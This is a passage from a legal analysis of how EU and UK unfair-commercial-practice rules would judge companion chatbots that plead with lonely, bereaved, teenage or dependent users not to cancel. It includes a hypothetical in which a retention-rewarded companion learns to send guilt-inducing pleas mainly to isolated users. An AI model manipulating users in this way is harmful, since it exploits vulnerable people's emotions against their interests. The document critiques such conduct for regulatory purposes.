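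One drawback of the approach is that it averages across users. Suppose that 1,000 users start to cancel and the tailored messages persuade 80 of them to stay. The typical reaction is still to leave, as the other 920 do. *Gut Springenheide* let national courts decide what percentage of misled consumers was significant, but it concerned misleading labels and predates recital 18, so it is uncertain whether 8% would be enough. If most of the 80 were lonely or dependent, the authority would have a better case under one of the group tests.

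How the authority describes the design also matters. "Training the model to be engaging" is too broad, because it describes almost every companion and much of the entertainment industry. In *Compass Banca*, the Court declined to condemn the combined offer in the abstract and directed the Italian judges to its details. A company could use that reasoning to defend any objective that sounds harmless when stated broadly. A description that includes B's exact secret is too narrow and brings back the problem of the single message. The most defensible description is probably between the two, such as "using confided information to resist cancellation". Every user who tries to cancel is exposed to that practice, and it is specific enough for a court to assess the circumstances.

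There may be no shared design. If the pleading emerged unexpectedly and only in B's conversations, the authority could still treat the single message as a practice under *UPC Magyarország*, but it would again have to ask how an average person would react to words written for B. If a shared design does exist and B seeks compensation, proof that the design keeps average users subscribed would not by itself prove that it caused B to renew.

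### Whether to replace the benchmark

The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law acknowledged a "growing mismatch" (quoted in Busch and colleagues) between the average-consumer benchmark and how consumers actually behave online, and found that this makes consumer law less effective. The dispute is over whether the legislature should therefore replace or redefine the benchmark, or let courts adapt it.

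The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), an umbrella group for national consumer associations, wants a new definition. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) argues that everyone is potentially vulnerable online, because businesses control the whole environment in which people choose and can keep testing and personalising it with real-time data. The *Compass Banca* judgment allows a flexible reading, which BEUC finds helpful, but BEUC thinks the judgment cannot establish that all consumers may be vulnerable online. The Commission's broader interpretations do not bind courts, so national results may differ. BEUC repeated its demand in a 2026 checklist, also titled *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*.

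Some scholars would go further than changing a definition and treat vulnerability as a universal human condition, not the exceptional status of certain groups. Hinrichs and De Hert, who describe this work, observe that the Court did not take up the idea. Its supporters consider it especially important where companies design systems to infer, amplify or even create weaknesses. B's case fits that description, since B was not dependent on anything when the subscription began.

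Lawyers who advise businesses tend to stress predictability. In *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke concedes that the definition of the average consumer often fails to reflect how people behave online, but warns that new benchmarks could undermine legal certainty and leave traders unsure which one applies. It considers the existing average, group and vulnerable-consumer tests flexible enough and thinks it may be too early to change them while recent reforms are still taking effect.

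Busch and colleagues also want to keep the benchmark, but would write the *Compass Banca* reasoning into the new law's recitals. If every consumer counted as vulnerable, they argue, the category would lose its legal meaning. Courts should instead consider how a system or situation weakens people's judgment when deciding what an average consumer would do. They wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among the members that supported the project. The centre says those companies bear no responsibility for the content.

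Keeping the benchmark does not guarantee predictable results, which weakens the argument from certainty. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to disagree about when someone has "duly established" the effect of a bias. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, likewise thinks the judgment allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. A company cannot find a clear answer in the present case law on whether its chatbot may plead with departing users. The objection that treating everyone as vulnerable would make the special category meaningless is stronger, because the law would still need a way to distinguish C, who is 15, from a typical adult.

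Neither side's preferred wording would fully solve the problem of personalisation. If the law described the average consumer as biased, tired and potentially vulnerable, an authority could more easily prove that a common cancellation message distorts decisions. But a judge looking at a message tuned to B's sensitivity would still be imagining its effect on somebody else. The judge could avoid that only by examining the shared design, or by considering B's own reaction and so giving up an objective benchmark.

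Under the Digital Fairness Act proposal, an authority that proved a breach of the new digital rules would not have to show how the average consumer would have reacted. But it would still need the general clause for any conduct by companion chatbots that those rules do not cover.

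## Practices "directed to a particular group" when each user meets a different chatbot

A judge who applies the average-consumer test has to ignore a user's loneliness, because the average consumer is not assumed to be lonely. But under the last part of Article 5(2)(b), if a company directs a practice to lonely people, the judge considers how the average lonely person would react.

In the standard examples, an advertiser chooses an audience in advance and shows everyone in it the same thing. In 2009 guidance reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission assessed a ringtone advertisement for teenagers by the likely reaction of the average teenager. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) uses the example of a television commercial shown just before a children's programme, which is assessed by its effect on the average child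 watching. A companion chatbot company might not choose an audience in advance or show every user the same thing.

### How the two group tests differ

The targeted-group test depends on whom the trader addresses, while the vulnerable-group test in Article 5(3) depends on whom the practice affects. A target group need not be vulnerable. If a company advertises to amateur cyclists, a court considers the average amateur cyclist, who may know more about bicycles than most people.

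| Condition | Targeted-group test, Article 5(2)(b) | Vulnerable-group test, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| The trader directs the practice to the group | Required | Not required |
| The group is particularly vulnerable | Not required | Required, because of infirmity, age or credulity |
| What kind of group | "Particular" | "Clearly identifiable" |
| The practice is likely to distort only this group's behaviour | Not required | Required |
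| The trader could foresee the distortion | Not required | Required |
| Whose reaction counts | The group's average member | The group's average member |

An authority with good evidence of targeting would therefore usually prefer Article 5(2)(b), because it would not have to argue that loneliness is a kind of infirmity or credulity. It would also avoid having to show under Article 5(3) that the practice is likely to distort the behaviour "only" of a vulnerable group, which is hard if a companion's plea also works on a fair number of people who are not lonely. Without evidence of targeting, the authority could use Article 5(3) instead.

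The targeted-group test does not always help consumers. A company that marketed its companion chatbot to people who build chatbots as a hobby could argue that the average member of this group knows why it sounds sad.

Courts have rarely had to decide these questions. *Not all consumers are the same* says it is safe to assume that neither group benchmark applies, because generally neither does. The Digital Fairness Act proposal would not obviously change this, because its rewording of Article 5(3) concerns who counts as vulnerable, not whom a trader has targeted.

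### What would show that a company targeted lonely people

Article 5(2)(b) uses the words "directed to", while recital 18 uses the stronger phrase "specifically aimed at a particular group". A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it. Under either wording, the group's members must share something besides an interest in the product. If "people who want an AI companion" counted as a particular group, so would every trader's customers, and courts would never need the average-consumer test.

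Advertising copy is the most accessible evidence of which group a practice is directed to. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on it in a 2013 case about an advertisement that urged players of the online game *Runes of Magic* to buy equipment for their characters. The court found that the advertisement targeted children because it addressed readers with the informal "du" throughout and used vocabulary typical of children. The case concerned the blacklist's ban on urging children to buy, not Article 5(2)(b), but the reasoning should carry over because a company can target a group through its choice of language without naming that group.

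Some companion marketing comes close to naming lonely people. An older version of Replika's app-store description offered the app to "anyone who wants a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". The company could argue that "anyone" doesn't single out a particular group. An authority could reply that people with social anxiety are a recognisable group, that many of them find it hard to make friends, and that the sentence offers them a way round that difficulty. Replika's current description promises to nudge users towards reconnecting with a friend, which suggests that the company expects some users to have lost touch with people. This is weaker evidence of targeting, and it also helps the company because it describes an attempt to make users less isolated.

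Other material is weaker evidence that a practice is directed to a particular group than it first seems. In 2025 the American start-up Friend, which sells an AI pendant, ran advertisements in the New York subway defining a friend as "someone who listens, responds, and supports you". Any passenger could see the posters, and the words describe the product, not its buyers. The name *AI Chat Girlfriend* is aimed at people who want a simulated girlfriend, but they are not necessarily lonely, and some have partners.

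Choices the public never sees could be better evidence. Developers give app stores keywords that users cannot read, and they can pay to appear when someone searches for a particular phrase. A company that paid to appear in searches for "no one to talk to", or that selected lonely people through an advertising platform, would have addressed them more clearly than most slogans do. *The Perfect Match?* (Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna, 2017) cites a press report that Facebook had shown advertisers how it could identify teenagers who felt insecure or worthless.

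However, a company might not use such a plain label. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde note that targeting may rest on a combination of characteristics, such as several demographic details and past online behaviour. A companion company might, for example, advertise to people over 60 who live alone and use their phones after midnight. None of these characteristics amounts to loneliness by itself, but together they describe A rather well, and an authority could reasonably infer that the company chose them for that reason.

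If a companion asks new users during onboarding how often they feel lonely, the company learns which users are lonely, but it doesn't necessarily treat them differently. It might use the answers only to suggest local clubs. But if it sends the distressed goodnight message only to people who answered "often", it has directed that message to lonely users, whatever its advertisements said.

The authority must prove that the company directed the specific practice it challenges to the group, because Article 5(2)(b) refers to a practice directed to a group, not a product. In the onboarding example, A may have joined after seeing an advertisement for bereaved people, and B after seeing one for practising Spanish. If both later receive the same message because they tried to cancel, A's advertisement does not show that the company directed that message to bereaved people. The authority could instead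 describe recruitment and retention as one course of conduct, in which the company attracts lonely people and then uses their loneliness to keep them. This argument would be convincing if most of the company's advertisements resembled the one A saw, but much less so if only one in fifty did.

### A general-purpose assistant used as a companion

A company that offers one assistant for recipes, spreadsheets and homework has not singled out lonely people, but Goutbeek's account of ChatGPT suggests that some of them use it as a companion. Suppose such an assistant ends every conversation with an invitation to continue. An office worker ignores it, but someone with nobody else to talk to stays for another hour.

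An authority could try to keep the test usable by inferring direction from effect. On this reading, a company directs a practice to a group if the practice works mainly on that group, whatever the company intended. A practical argument for this reading is that a company that sells to everybody has no reason to write "for lonely people" in an advertisement, so a narrow reading would favour the largest providers, whose advertising is general.

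The wording of Article 5(2)(b) counts heavily against treating a practice's effect on a group as enough to show that it is directed to that group. The provision first mentions the average consumer whom a practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed", and only then practices "directed to a particular group", so a practice can evidently reach people without being directed to them. Article 5(3) is a further obstacle, because it already covers untargeted practices and sets its own conditions. If effect were enough to show direction, an authority could avoid all those conditions by relying on Article 5(2)(b), and Article 5(3) would serve hardly any purpose.

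The effect reading therefore goes too far when applied to an invitation that every user receives. The authority may have a stronger case if it challenges a smaller part of the service. The provider of a general assistant might add a "companion" mode with its own advertising, send evening notifications only to people who have discussed a break-up, or place advertisements only in conversations about grief. Each is a separate practice that the provider can direct to a group, even though the assistant as a whole is for everyone. The assistant's ordinary replies would remain under the average-consumer test or, if its conditions are met, Article 5(3).

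### Targeting that nobody chose

Unlike the assistant in the previous example, a companion trained to keep people subscribed may treat some users differently from others, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

The mechanism resembles A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page or message to different users and keeps the more effective one. When software automates the tests, it can also predict which version will work on which person. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde observe that companies can find the most persuasive technique for each consumer this way without knowing what the individual changes do. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, describe a similar process in which a system analyses how someone uses a video service and varies the pressure to subscribe over a long period. The user may come to believe that subscribing was entirely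 their own idea.

Suppose a companion chatbot can answer a cancellation request with either a plain confirmation or a plea, and the system receives a reward for every user who stays. The figures below are invented.

| Users who start to cancel | Stay after a plain confirmation | Stay after a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Those who have mentioned spending evenings alone | 10 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| Everyone else | 10 in 100 | 8 in 100 |

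In the first row, the plea triples the number of users who stay. In the second, it annoys people and slightly reduces the number who stay. A system that can read past conversations will learn to plead with users who spend their evenings alone and to let the others leave. No employee has selected lonely people, and the company's instructions need not contain the word "lonely".

The design objective could be used to infer that a practice is directed to a particular group. The company chose to reward the system for retaining users, gave it access to what they had confided, and allowed it to treat them differently from one another. It delegated the choice of audience, much as a firm does when it pays salespeople on commission and lets them decide whom to visit. If the salespeople discover that widows buy most and begin to visit only widows, their visits are directed to widows, even if head office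 never mentioned them.

A company would answer that its objective was to keep every subscriber, so the practice was directed to all of them. It could add that recital 18 requires a practice to be "specifically aimed" at a group, and that aiming at a group means choosing it. The authority could point out that Article 11 allows courts to stop a practice without proof of intention, and that the 2021 Guidance, as summarised by the law firm Wiggin (2022), does not require intention for a dark pattern either. But both points concern whether a practice is unlawful, so a court could accept them and still hold that nobody directed the plea to a particular group.

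The company is right that a broad objective does not by itself identify a group. Before training, a reward for retention could have led the system to press hardest on students, night-shift workers or nobody in particular. The system's actual behaviour is better evidence. If it sends pleas to people who mention being alone and plain confirmations to everyone else, it treats the two groups differently, and in ordinary English the pleas are directed to the first group. The general-purpose assistant differs because its invitation went to everybody, though it had a stronger effect on some.

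This reading would cover some practices that few would call predatory, such as a streaming service recommending another episode at two in the morning because it has learned that this makes people with insomnia watch more. But targeting only determines whose reaction the court considers, here the average insomniac's. The authority would still have to prove both conditions of the general clause.

The outcome then depends on showing different treatment, which the company may not have looked for. If it looked, found that its companion pleaded mostly with isolated users, and left the system running, its argument that nobody chose those users would be much weaker, because it chose to continue. If it never looked, a court that required a deliberate choice would in effect reward it for not checking. This is a good reason to judge whether a practice is "directed to" a group by how the system behaves.

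### A group of one

The system in the table sorts people into two groups, but a personalised model can adapt to B alone. It may have learned that B ignores flattery but gives in to guilt, most readily on Sundays after speaking to a sister. Perhaps nobody else receives a message built on that combination. The practice is clearly directed to B, but Article 5(2)(b) requires a group with an average member.

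Regulators have suggested treating the targeted person as the group. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets took this view in its 2020 guidance on protecting online consumers. According to Terryn and Martos Marquez, the Commission's 2021 Guidance also allows a court to assess a personalised practice from the perspective of a single targeted person. They think this might allow a less strict standard than the rational average consumer.

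This would change B's case considerably. In a group with only one member, the average member is B, so the judge would consider B's own sensitivity to guilt, which the average-consumer test leaves out. The benchmark would match B more closely the more precisely the company had adapted its message to B, so personalisation would no longer give the company a legal advantage.

Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubt that the Directive allows a single user to count as a group, since its wording requires an actual group. The term "average member" supports their objection, because it makes little sense for one person. The AI Act supports it too, because its reference to exploiting the vulnerabilities of a natural person shows that the EU legislature can protect individuals explicitly when it intends to. *UPC Magyarország* does not resolve the problem, because it left the benchmark unchanged.

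Treating one user as a group would also make an objective test subjective. If B stayed because of the message, the company could hardly argue that the message was unlikely to affect the average member of a group consisting only of B. It could still defend itself on professional diligence or argue that B made an informed decision, but the benchmark itself would exclude very little. Courts could not easily confine this approach to software either, because a door-to-door seller who notices a photograph of a late husband and changes his pitch is also addressing one person. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) similarly criticises attempts to personalise vulnerability. It argues that emotion still drives consumption and that focusing on situational vulnerability risks shifting attention from emotional influence to platform architecture, even though people also lie to and defraud one another without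 such systems.

The seller guesses from a photograph, while the chatbot company may hold a year of B's conversations and a record of which messages worked. Uncertainty about how an individual will react is a good reason to judge traders by an average, but a weaker one when the trader has measured that individual's reactions. Even so, the Directive itself uses the word "group", and guidance cannot remove it.

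Alternatively, a court could stay closer to the text by defining the group by the trait that the company exploits. Only B received that exact message, but other users also give in to guilt. The court could ask how the average guilt-prone user would react to a message written to produce guilt. It would then have a real group with an average member, and could leave out B's sister and the Sundays.

Defining the group can easily become circular. If it consists of everyone on whom guilt-inducing messages work, its average member will by definition react to them, and the authority will have proved distortion just by how it defined the group. Helberger and colleagues come close to this problem when they suggest that the law may need to recognise new vulnerable groups online, such as people who use smart devices to track their own behaviour and people who are particularly susceptible to digital manipulation.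 A court can identify the self-trackers without knowing how they respond to advertising, but it cannot identify the second group that way because its members are defined by their response.

The authority therefore needs a trait that it can establish before looking at the effect of the message. It may find one in the company's own data. If the company's system scored each user's responsiveness to guilt from earlier conversations, the high scorers would be a group that existed before anyone tried to cancel. The authority could also define the group by what users had said, for example "users who have told the companion that they feel bad about leaving it". This description fits B and probably many others, and it leaves open whether the average member of the group would keep paying because of a plea.

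There may be no such score, because a language model can adapt to B using B's past messages without placing B in any category. The authority would then have to define the group afterwards, and the company could fairly ask why the authority had chosen that trait rather than B's age of 34, daily use or past interest in learning Spanish. In Strycharz and Duivenvoorde's view, personalisation at the individual level makes it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine which group a company has targeted or how that group's average member would respond.

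The content of the message narrows the choice. If it refers to B's guilt about leaving, the relevant trait is guilt rather than B's interest in Spanish. A court could reasonably accept a group defined by that trait when the message plainly plays on it and other users share it. The court would have much more difficulty if the message's effect depended on something unique to B, such as a private joke with the sister. It would have to either accept a group of one, against the natural meaning of the Directive's text, or return to the average consumer, who wouldn't understand the joke.

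*Redesigning the UCPD for the age of personalised marketing* argues that the Directive's general clauses and consumer benchmarks are unfit to protect people against harmful personalised marketing, and proposes redesigning both. The DSA Observatory would start by making it explicit in the general clause that a trader breaches professional diligence by exploiting digital vulnerability, meaning vulnerability that arises from the relation between a user and a digital system. An authority could then establish that breach without identifying a group to which B belongs. But unless the legislature also changed the clause's other condition, material distortion, the court would still have to decide whose behaviour the message was likely to distort.

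## Whether loneliness or dependence makes a consumer "particularly vulnerable"

An authority that cannot show whom a company targeted can still use Article 5(3), but it must explain why the affected users are particularly vulnerable. The Directive lists infirmity, age and credulity as grounds, but not loneliness or dependence on a product.

The same cancellation message might keep three adults paying: one who was lonely before downloading the app, one with diagnosed depression, and one who became dependent on the companion by using it. Only the user with depression clearly meets one of the directive's listed grounds for vulnerability.

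### Whether the list is closed

In *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, Ondrejová (2025) argues that the list of three grounds in Article 5(3) is exhaustive. The Article protects people who are vulnerable "because of" those grounds, and nothing in its wording suggests that they are only examples. She also argues that the Directive harmonises the law fully, so national courts may not add grounds by interpreting it generously. On her view, financial distress, unemployment and digital vulnerability cannot count on their own if the person otherwise meets the standard of the average consumer. An advantage of this reading is that traders can predict who is protected.

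The Commission, by contrast, describes the grounds as "indicative only" in its 2021 Guidance (quoted in Ondrejová) and accepts that vulnerability can also depend on context. Recital 19 of the Directive supports this reading by referring to "characteristics such as" age, infirmity and credulity. But the article itself, which takes precedence over the recital, omits the words "such as".

Ondrejová's argument from harmonisation is weaker than her argument from the wording. Full harmonisation prevents member states from going further than the Directive, but it does not determine how far the Directive goes. If the Court of Justice decided that the three grounds were examples, that reading would apply in all 27 member states, so the law would remain just as uniform.

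No Court of Justice ruling settles the point. The Court discussed vulnerable buyers in *Buet* (382/87), but that was in 1989, sixteen years before the Directive. In that case, it upheld a French ban on selling educational material door to door. As Ondrejová recounts, the Court saw a higher risk of ill-considered purchases when sellers offered long language courses or teaching materials, because the likely customers had fallen behind in their education and wanted to catch up. That made them particularly vulnerable to a seller who promised better job prospects.

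These customers, who were not necessarily ill, old or credulous, lacked something important that the seller offered to supply. The same could be said of a lonely person looking at an advertisement for an AI companion, so *Buet* gives some support to the wider reading. However, the Court was deciding whether France could justify a restriction on trade, not interpreting a list of grounds. A company could also argue that the EU legislature adopted Article 5(3) sixteen years after the judgment and still left out social disadvantage.

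### How loneliness could fit a closed list

Ondrejová's list of grounds is closed but covers many people. Under infirmity, which she calls weakness, she includes illness, pregnancy, addiction, the death of a loved one and being stranded at an airport. She also thinks a divorce or break-up can make an otherwise prudent consumer particularly vulnerable. Unemployment is not a ground in itself, but she accepts that unemployed people may be too ready to believe an employment agency.

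The dispute over the list therefore affects what an authority must prove more than who can be protected. If the list is open, the authority can argue that loneliness itself made users vulnerable, but if it is closed, the authority must show that loneliness weakened them or made them more trusting. Ondrejová also requires an objective, general assessment, so an educated adult with no recognised weakness does not qualify as vulnerable just by being trusting.

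Infirmity is the obvious ground for a user with a diagnosis. Depression is a mental infirmity on either reading, but the authority would still have to show that it makes users more vulnerable to the practice. Asthma, for example, is also an infirmity, but it does not make it harder for users to leave a chatbot that says it will miss them.

Loneliness without a diagnosis is a harder case because it is not an illness. The closest support comes from a 2015 judgment of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court on people arranging a funeral. According to Ondrejová, such people usually lack information they need, and their ability to make decisions is significantly impaired. If grief can count as a weakness without any medical condition, perhaps severe isolation can too. But a bereaved person has to buy an unfamiliar service within days, whereas a lonely person may have lived alone for years and made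 sensible purchases throughout. An authority that relied on the funeral case would need to show that isolation impairs decisions about companion chatbots in particular.

Lawyers use the word "credulity" neutrally, to describe people who for any reason believe certain claims more readily than others do. Ondrejová repeats an example from the 2021 Guidance, in which a trader offers "winning" lottery tickets on a website, knowing that this will attract credulous people such as those in debt. Debt is not a listed ground, but it gives people a reason to want the claim to be true. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court reasoned similarly about illness in two 2014 judgments, holding that sick people are less critical of advertisements that promise a cure, and that the average person with a disease is more likely to believe such a claim than a healthy person.

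An advertisement promising that a companion will end loneliness could have the same effect on lonely people. Credulity is therefore a promising ground for challenging a misleading sales pitch. It is much less useful against the chatbot's plea when a user tries to cancel, because many users know that the chatbot will not spend the evening alone and keep paying out of attachment.

Ondrejová's account of credulity partly closes this gap. She thinks people usually become credulous towards a particular person. For example, a bright, university-educated pet owner may trust whatever a vet recommends when the animal is seriously ill. Similarly, a user might be sceptical of every insurance salesman but trust a companion's advice on whether to upgrade. Her account would cover a companion that gives advice, but not one that only begs the user to stay, because begging isn't advice.

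### Age as a ground for users A and C

The age criterion covers both A, who is 68, and C, who is 15. Loneliness can help explain why age makes older people vulnerable. Ondrejová notes that older people are generally considered vulnerable to burglar alarm sellers who exaggerate local crime, particularly because older people are often lonely.

Age may not help A much, however. If the group is simply "older people", its average member may be married, sociable and willing to cancel a chatbot subscription. A's recent bereavement describes his situation better, and the funeral judgment suggests that a court could treat it as an infirmity. But the vulnerability has to exist when the company uses the practice. If A tries to cancel three years after his wife's death, the authority would need evidence that grief still affects his decisions. By then he might be lonely in the ordinary way, and the authority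 would have to make the harder argument that ordinary loneliness makes him vulnerable.

C's case is easier, since the average 15-year-old is much closer to C than the average older person is to A. Ondrejová's examples of practices that exploit adolescents' immaturity include a mobile phone advertisement suggesting that a loyalty scheme will help them make and keep friends. A companion chatbot is itself sold as a friend. C could explain how a language model works and still find it hard to ignore one that sounds hurt, so C may be vulnerable even if, as the company might argue, teenagers understand the technology better than most adults do.

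### Dependence that the product created

B had no listed ground at sign-up, so an authority would probably have to present B's later dependence as a mental infirmity.

Ondrejová supports this approach by counting addiction as a weakness. Her examples are gamblers and people addicted to alcohol, tobacco or other drugs, and she says that someone addicted to alcohol is susceptible to advertisements that show a drink being poured. Dependence on a companion is less well established. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder but has no entry for dependence on a chatbot, so an authority would probably need expert evidence that B's condition is comparable. Most regular users would not meet that standard. For example, someone who enjoys talking to a companion every night but would cancel if the price doubled is not dependent on it.

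Article 5(3) requires the group to be particularly vulnerable "to the practice or the underlying product" because of infirmity, age or credulity. The reference to the underlying product helps B, who is vulnerable to the companion itself and not just to its cancellation message. But the authority must still identify one of the three causes. Arguing only that B is vulnerable because the product is hard to leave would restate the vulnerability without identifying its cause.

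The authority can avoid this by proving B's dependence with evidence other than B's reaction to the plea. It could show that B had tried several times to cut down, was losing sleep or had stopped seeing friends. Once that evidence had established an infirmity, the authority could argue that the infirmity makes people like B particularly vulnerable to a plea to stay.

The company could still object that it should not be held to a stricter standard because customers grew attached to its product. Recital 19 calls the grounds "characteristics", which suggests qualities that people already have before they use a product, whereas B's dependence is a relationship with one product. If that were enough, people attached to a popular television series or a good coffee subscription might also count as a vulnerable group.

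Article 5(3) does not support a general exclusion of vulnerability created by the trader. It applies to people who "are" particularly vulnerable and sets no condition on how they became so. Whether a drinks advertisement exploits an alcoholic's addiction does not depend on which brewery was responsible for the addiction. An exclusion would also have the strange result that the company that caused B's dependence could rely on it, while a competitor that advertised to B could not. The requirement that the vulnerability be particular and amount to an infirmity already excludes people who merely like a television series.

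A Czech judgment on older consumers offers modest further support. In 2014 the Municipal Court in Prague considered a trader who had promised gifts, including three large salamis and a neck of pork, to people who attended a sales demonstration, and then failed to provide them. Ondrejová reports that the court thought consumers at such events often believe completely unrealistic claims. The trader had arranged the event at which people became so easy to persuade, and the court did not treat this as a reason to expect them to be more sceptical.

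Even if a court accepts that B's dependence counts, Article 5(3) covers only part of what happened. Suppose B became dependent in the sixth month and tried to cancel in the eighth. The court could judge the cancellation message by its effect on the average dependent user. But B was not dependent in the first month, so the court would have to judge the goodnight messages sent then by their effect on the average consumer. The vulnerable-group test may protect B from a company that exploits an existing dependence, but it does not cover the conduct that made B dependent. An authority could try to treat all eight months as one course of conduct, but it would then have to explain how a practice could be likely to affect only dependent users at a time when B was not one of them.

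### The argument that anyone can be vulnerable online

Ondrejová and the Commission disagree about how far the list extends, but both look for a condition or situation that distinguishes some consumers from others. The OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* calls the traditional version of this the "class-based approach", in which policymakers regard particular groups as inherently vulnerable. It also notes that no definition of consumer vulnerability is accepted globally.

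In a study published by BEUC (2021), Natali Helberger and her co-authors examined whether the Directive's idea of fairness was still adequate when companies monitor behaviour, mine data and nudge people towards certain choices. They proposed a different starting point, that digital vulnerability can affect anyone.

The argument is particularly persuasive for companion chatbots. A person is always vulnerable to something in particular, and Article 5(3) reflects this by referring to the practice and the product. In a traditional shop, the seller knows little about each customer, so customers' own characteristics largely determine who is at risk. A companion company knows far more about its users and can act on it. Everyone is sometimes exhausted, rejected or frightened, and a chatbot that talks to someone every night will be talking to them at those times. Who gives in to a commercial practice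 then depends less on what users were like at sign-up than on how well the system detects such moments and responds to them. A law that lists weak groups in advance will therefore fail to cover B.

A 2026 DSA Observatory brief that Helberger co-wrote argues that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies' advantages in power and information make it easier for them to use such designs. If that is right, dependent users are a foreseeable result of how a company earns its money.

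Busch and colleagues' objection that vulnerability loses its legal meaning if it covers everyone is particularly strong under Article 5(3). If the vulnerable group contains all consumers, its average member is the average consumer, which is the benchmark the court was trying to replace. The group would also fail the requirement that the practice be likely to distort "only" its members' behaviour, because nobody would be outside it. In practice, an authority with a small staff also has to decide whose complaints to investigate first, and a category that includes every adult gives it no reason to start with C's.

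Ondrejová draws a similar conclusion from the word "particularly". She accepts that any consumer may be vulnerable in practice, but argues that the legislature protected only those who are more vulnerable than normal. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) also treats vulnerable consumers as a group that needs special attention because they are often more susceptible than others. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in keeping the category narrow.

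Helberger and her co-authors reply by distinguishing a disposition to be vulnerable, which everyone has in digital markets, from vulnerability that has actually developed in a particular person. Similarly, everyone can catch influenza, but a doctor can still tell who has it. On this view, B was disposed to become dependent in the first month and was dependent by the eighth, so B belongs to a distinct group only by then.

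The reply preserves the idea of a group, but the group is now people in a particular state, such as dependence, rather than everyone. This is close to the context-dependent vulnerability that the Commission already recognises, and an authority would still have to fit it into Article 5(3). The broader claim that anyone can become vulnerable is more useful elsewhere in the Directive, as a reason either to assume less resistance from the average consumer or to expect more care from companies.

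Some critics object to categories of vulnerability altogether. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argues that new consumer rules based on categories such as age or health would overlap with data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which already restrict the use of sensitive data in advertising. This argument is only partly convincing for companions, because data protection law may determine whether a company can use what A said about his wife to choose an advertisement, but it does not directly determine whether a plea that uses no personal data unfairly keeps A subscribed.

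### The United Kingdom's open list

The United Kingdom has left the EU and no longer has to follow the Directive's wording. Its *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced the British regulations that had implemented the Directive, and its rules on unfair practices have applied since 6 April 2025. The Act keeps the test of the average member of a vulnerable group but changes the grounds for vulnerability, as the Commission now proposes to do.

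| | Directive, Article 5(3) | UK Act, section 247 | Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Mental or physical infirmity | Physical or mental health | Disability |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credulity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circumstances | Not mentioned | "The circumstances they are in" | A specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment |
| Other grounds | Disputed | Possible, because the list is introduced by "among other things" | No equivalent words in the proposed list |

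In Britain an authority could treat loneliness as a circumstance, without having to present it as an illness or a form of credulity. The official guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices*, gives mourning, divorce and losing a job as examples of relevant circumstances, and includes psychological distress under health. It does not mention loneliness, but a lack of company is a circumstance in the ordinary sense of the word. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Consumer vulnerability*, a 2021 guide for businesses, lists "loneliness or social isolation" as a possible cause of situational vulnerability. The guide is practical advice and predates the Act, so it is weak evidence of what the Act means, but it shows that British traders had been told to consider loneliness before companion chatbots became common.

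Being in mourning would clearly give User A a ground under the British Act. B has a stronger case than under the Directive, but success is still not certain. The Act covers people who are vulnerable to a practice "because of the product to which it relates". Read literally, this could include a dependence that the product caused, but the guidance applies the phrase to products that interest only or mainly a vulnerable group. B could more safely rely on mental health or on the circumstance of being dependent.

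The British Act's broad list of grounds removes the preliminary argument about whether loneliness can count as a reason for vulnerability, but it does not make every lonely user particularly vulnerable. An authority would still have to prove that loneliness made the group particularly vulnerable to being led, by the companion's requests to stay, into a decision its members would not otherwise have taken.

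### Whether loneliness would be grave enough under the proposed Act

Before publishing its proposal, the Commission consulted on several general measures, including one to stop companies from exploiting consumers' possible temporary vulnerabilities (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). The proposed Article 5(3) addresses part of that problem. Besides disability, age and credulity, it covers "any specific misfortune or circumstance", a phrase taken from Article 9(c), but only if this is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

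A's bereavement fits this wording well. The death of a spouse is a specific misfortune, and the Czech funeral judgment shows that a court can accept that bereavement impairs decisions. As under the present rule, the argument would weaken with time.

Ordinary loneliness would probably not be enough. The word "specific" suits an event with a date, such as a death, a redundancy or a break-up, better than a feeling that has lasted for years. "Circumstance" is broader and might include moving to a city where one knows nobody. But the consumer's judgment must still be impaired, and lonely people can usually judge a purchase as well as anyone else. Someone without friends nearby who pays 20 euros a month for conversation may simply value it more than the average consumer does, and that preference would not show impaired judgment.

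Severe isolation could be different, because a person whose only regular conversation is with a companion chatbot may be so afraid of losing it that they cannot weigh the price or the alternatives. A court could also apply the requirement to a single decision and ask whether loneliness impaired the user's judgment about a particular message, even if they made every other purchase sensibly. That interpretation would suit companion chatbots, because a chatbot's plea not to be left alone appeals directly to something a lonely person fears. The proposed wording does not rule it out, but the word "gravity" suggests that the legislature would not want to include every user who is briefly lonely.

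The proposal may protect fewer lonely people than the 2021 Guidance does, because it covers only sufficiently grave circumstances, while the Guidance recognises vulnerability that depends on context without setting such a threshold. A company could argue that the legislature, by setting one, had excluded less serious circumstances. Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" could also narrow protection. The Court of Justice has interpreted disability in EU employment law as a long-term limitation, and if it used the same meaning here, a short episode of depression might no longer qualify on health grounds. The user would then have to show that it was a sufficiently grave circumstance.

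An authority could respond that the European Commission promises in its explanatory memorandum to maintain the level of consumer protection. A court should therefore hesitate to read the new words as lowering it. But the memorandum is not part of the law, and Parliament and the Council could make the point clearer by restoring "infirmity" or removing the reference to gravity.

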